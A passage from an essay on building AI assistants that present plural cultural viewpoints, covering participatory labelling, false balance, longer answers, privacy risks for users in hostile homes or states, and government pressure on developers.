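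Civil society groups have run smaller exercises with people who have more at stake. In India, Tattle and the Centre for Internet and Society built Uli, a browser tool that hides gendered abuse. The tool relies on posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English that were labelled by women and LGBTQ people from the region, who knew this abuse from their work and lives, so their judgement went directly into the product. The group was small and did not claim to speak for India, which is an advantage as long as users know who its members are.

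A developer localizing an assistant for Indonesia could combine these approaches. A random sample would show how common each view is, and discussions with groups such as domestic workers, religious students and divorced women would bring out reasons that a survey misses. The developer could then publish which suggestions it rejected and why, so that the people who made them could respond.

### What it costs

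An assistant that looks for disagreement may see disagreement that isn't there. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) presents a test built from Reddit discussions and argument maps from the debating site Kialo. Models overestimated the number of viewpoints in the material and misread concessions, in which a writer grants an opponent's point before rejecting it. A model that makes this mistake might tell the daughter that women's groups are divided over forced marriage because one of their leaflets begins with the concession that many arranged marriages are happy.

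An assistant can also create what Sorensen and colleagues call false balance by giving too much weight to real but marginal disagreement. Female genital cutting is medically harmful whatever local opinion is, and a protection on the human-rights floor still applies when some people dispute it. If the assistant tells an Indonesian woman that some Indonesians refuse their parents' choice, it seems that, to be consistent, it should tell a Danish woman that some Danes think she should accept her parents' choice. It can do so if she asks what people think, but she asked whether she has to accept it, and in both countries the legal answer comes first. An assistant can limit these errors by mentioning a disagreement only when it can point to a survey, a court case or an organization, and by admitting when it does not know how many people hold a view.

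The answers also get longer. The third reply to the woman in Bandung has 102 words, more than twice as many as either of the others, which could matter to someone who reads slowly or uses a voice assistant. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models prompted to present many views wrote much longer answers than models trained to do so, which suggests that training can remove some of the excess.

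*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that users would tolerate replies that present several views. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated replies on 20 disputed political issues. The balanced replies gave each side one short paragraph and closed with a sentence on the trade-offs. On average, participants' approval of them was less than 10 percent lower than their approval of replies that took their own side. People on opposite sides of an issue also approved of the balanced replies almost equally. The study concerned political arguments, and it measured approval rather than whether the replies helped anyone decide. People who must make a practical decision soon, such as someone planning a wedding for next month, may have less patience with a survey of opinion.

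Longer and more candid conversations are more dangerous for users whose phones other people read. The question about what would happen at home is the most useful part of the third reply, but it invites the woman to type out what she would least like her brother to find. Dunivin and colleagues propose that a model ask for missing context, which carries the same risk. Where the state punishes homosexuality or leaving the faith, an assistant that asks users about their identity creates a record that could be used as evidence against them.

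Developers can reduce this danger. The assistant can ask about circumstances that would change its advice, such as whether the woman has her own income, rather than about her beliefs. Before going into detail, it can check whether the conversation is private and explain how to delete it. It can wait to write out a plan for refusing until she wants one. The first reply can still state the law, since a brother who reads it would learn that forcing her is a crime. These steps don't protect a woman whose family would punish her just for asking.

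Some governments will refuse to allow any of this. A ministry that wants an assistant to express national values will not welcome one that mentions citizens who reject them. Developers cannot rely on the model alone to resist a government's instructions. Samway and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in English but not in other languages, where its answers varied much more with the persona they assigned it.

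A company can obey a ban and tell users that the law is the reason. If the government forbids even that notice, the company has to choose between giving a false picture and leaving. Leaving would also harm people, because women who used the assistant to learn about divorce or inheritance would lose it, and many would move to an official assistant that presents the government's view as their own. A company might reasonably stay to help with homework and farming while refusing to build anything that advises people on how they ought to live.
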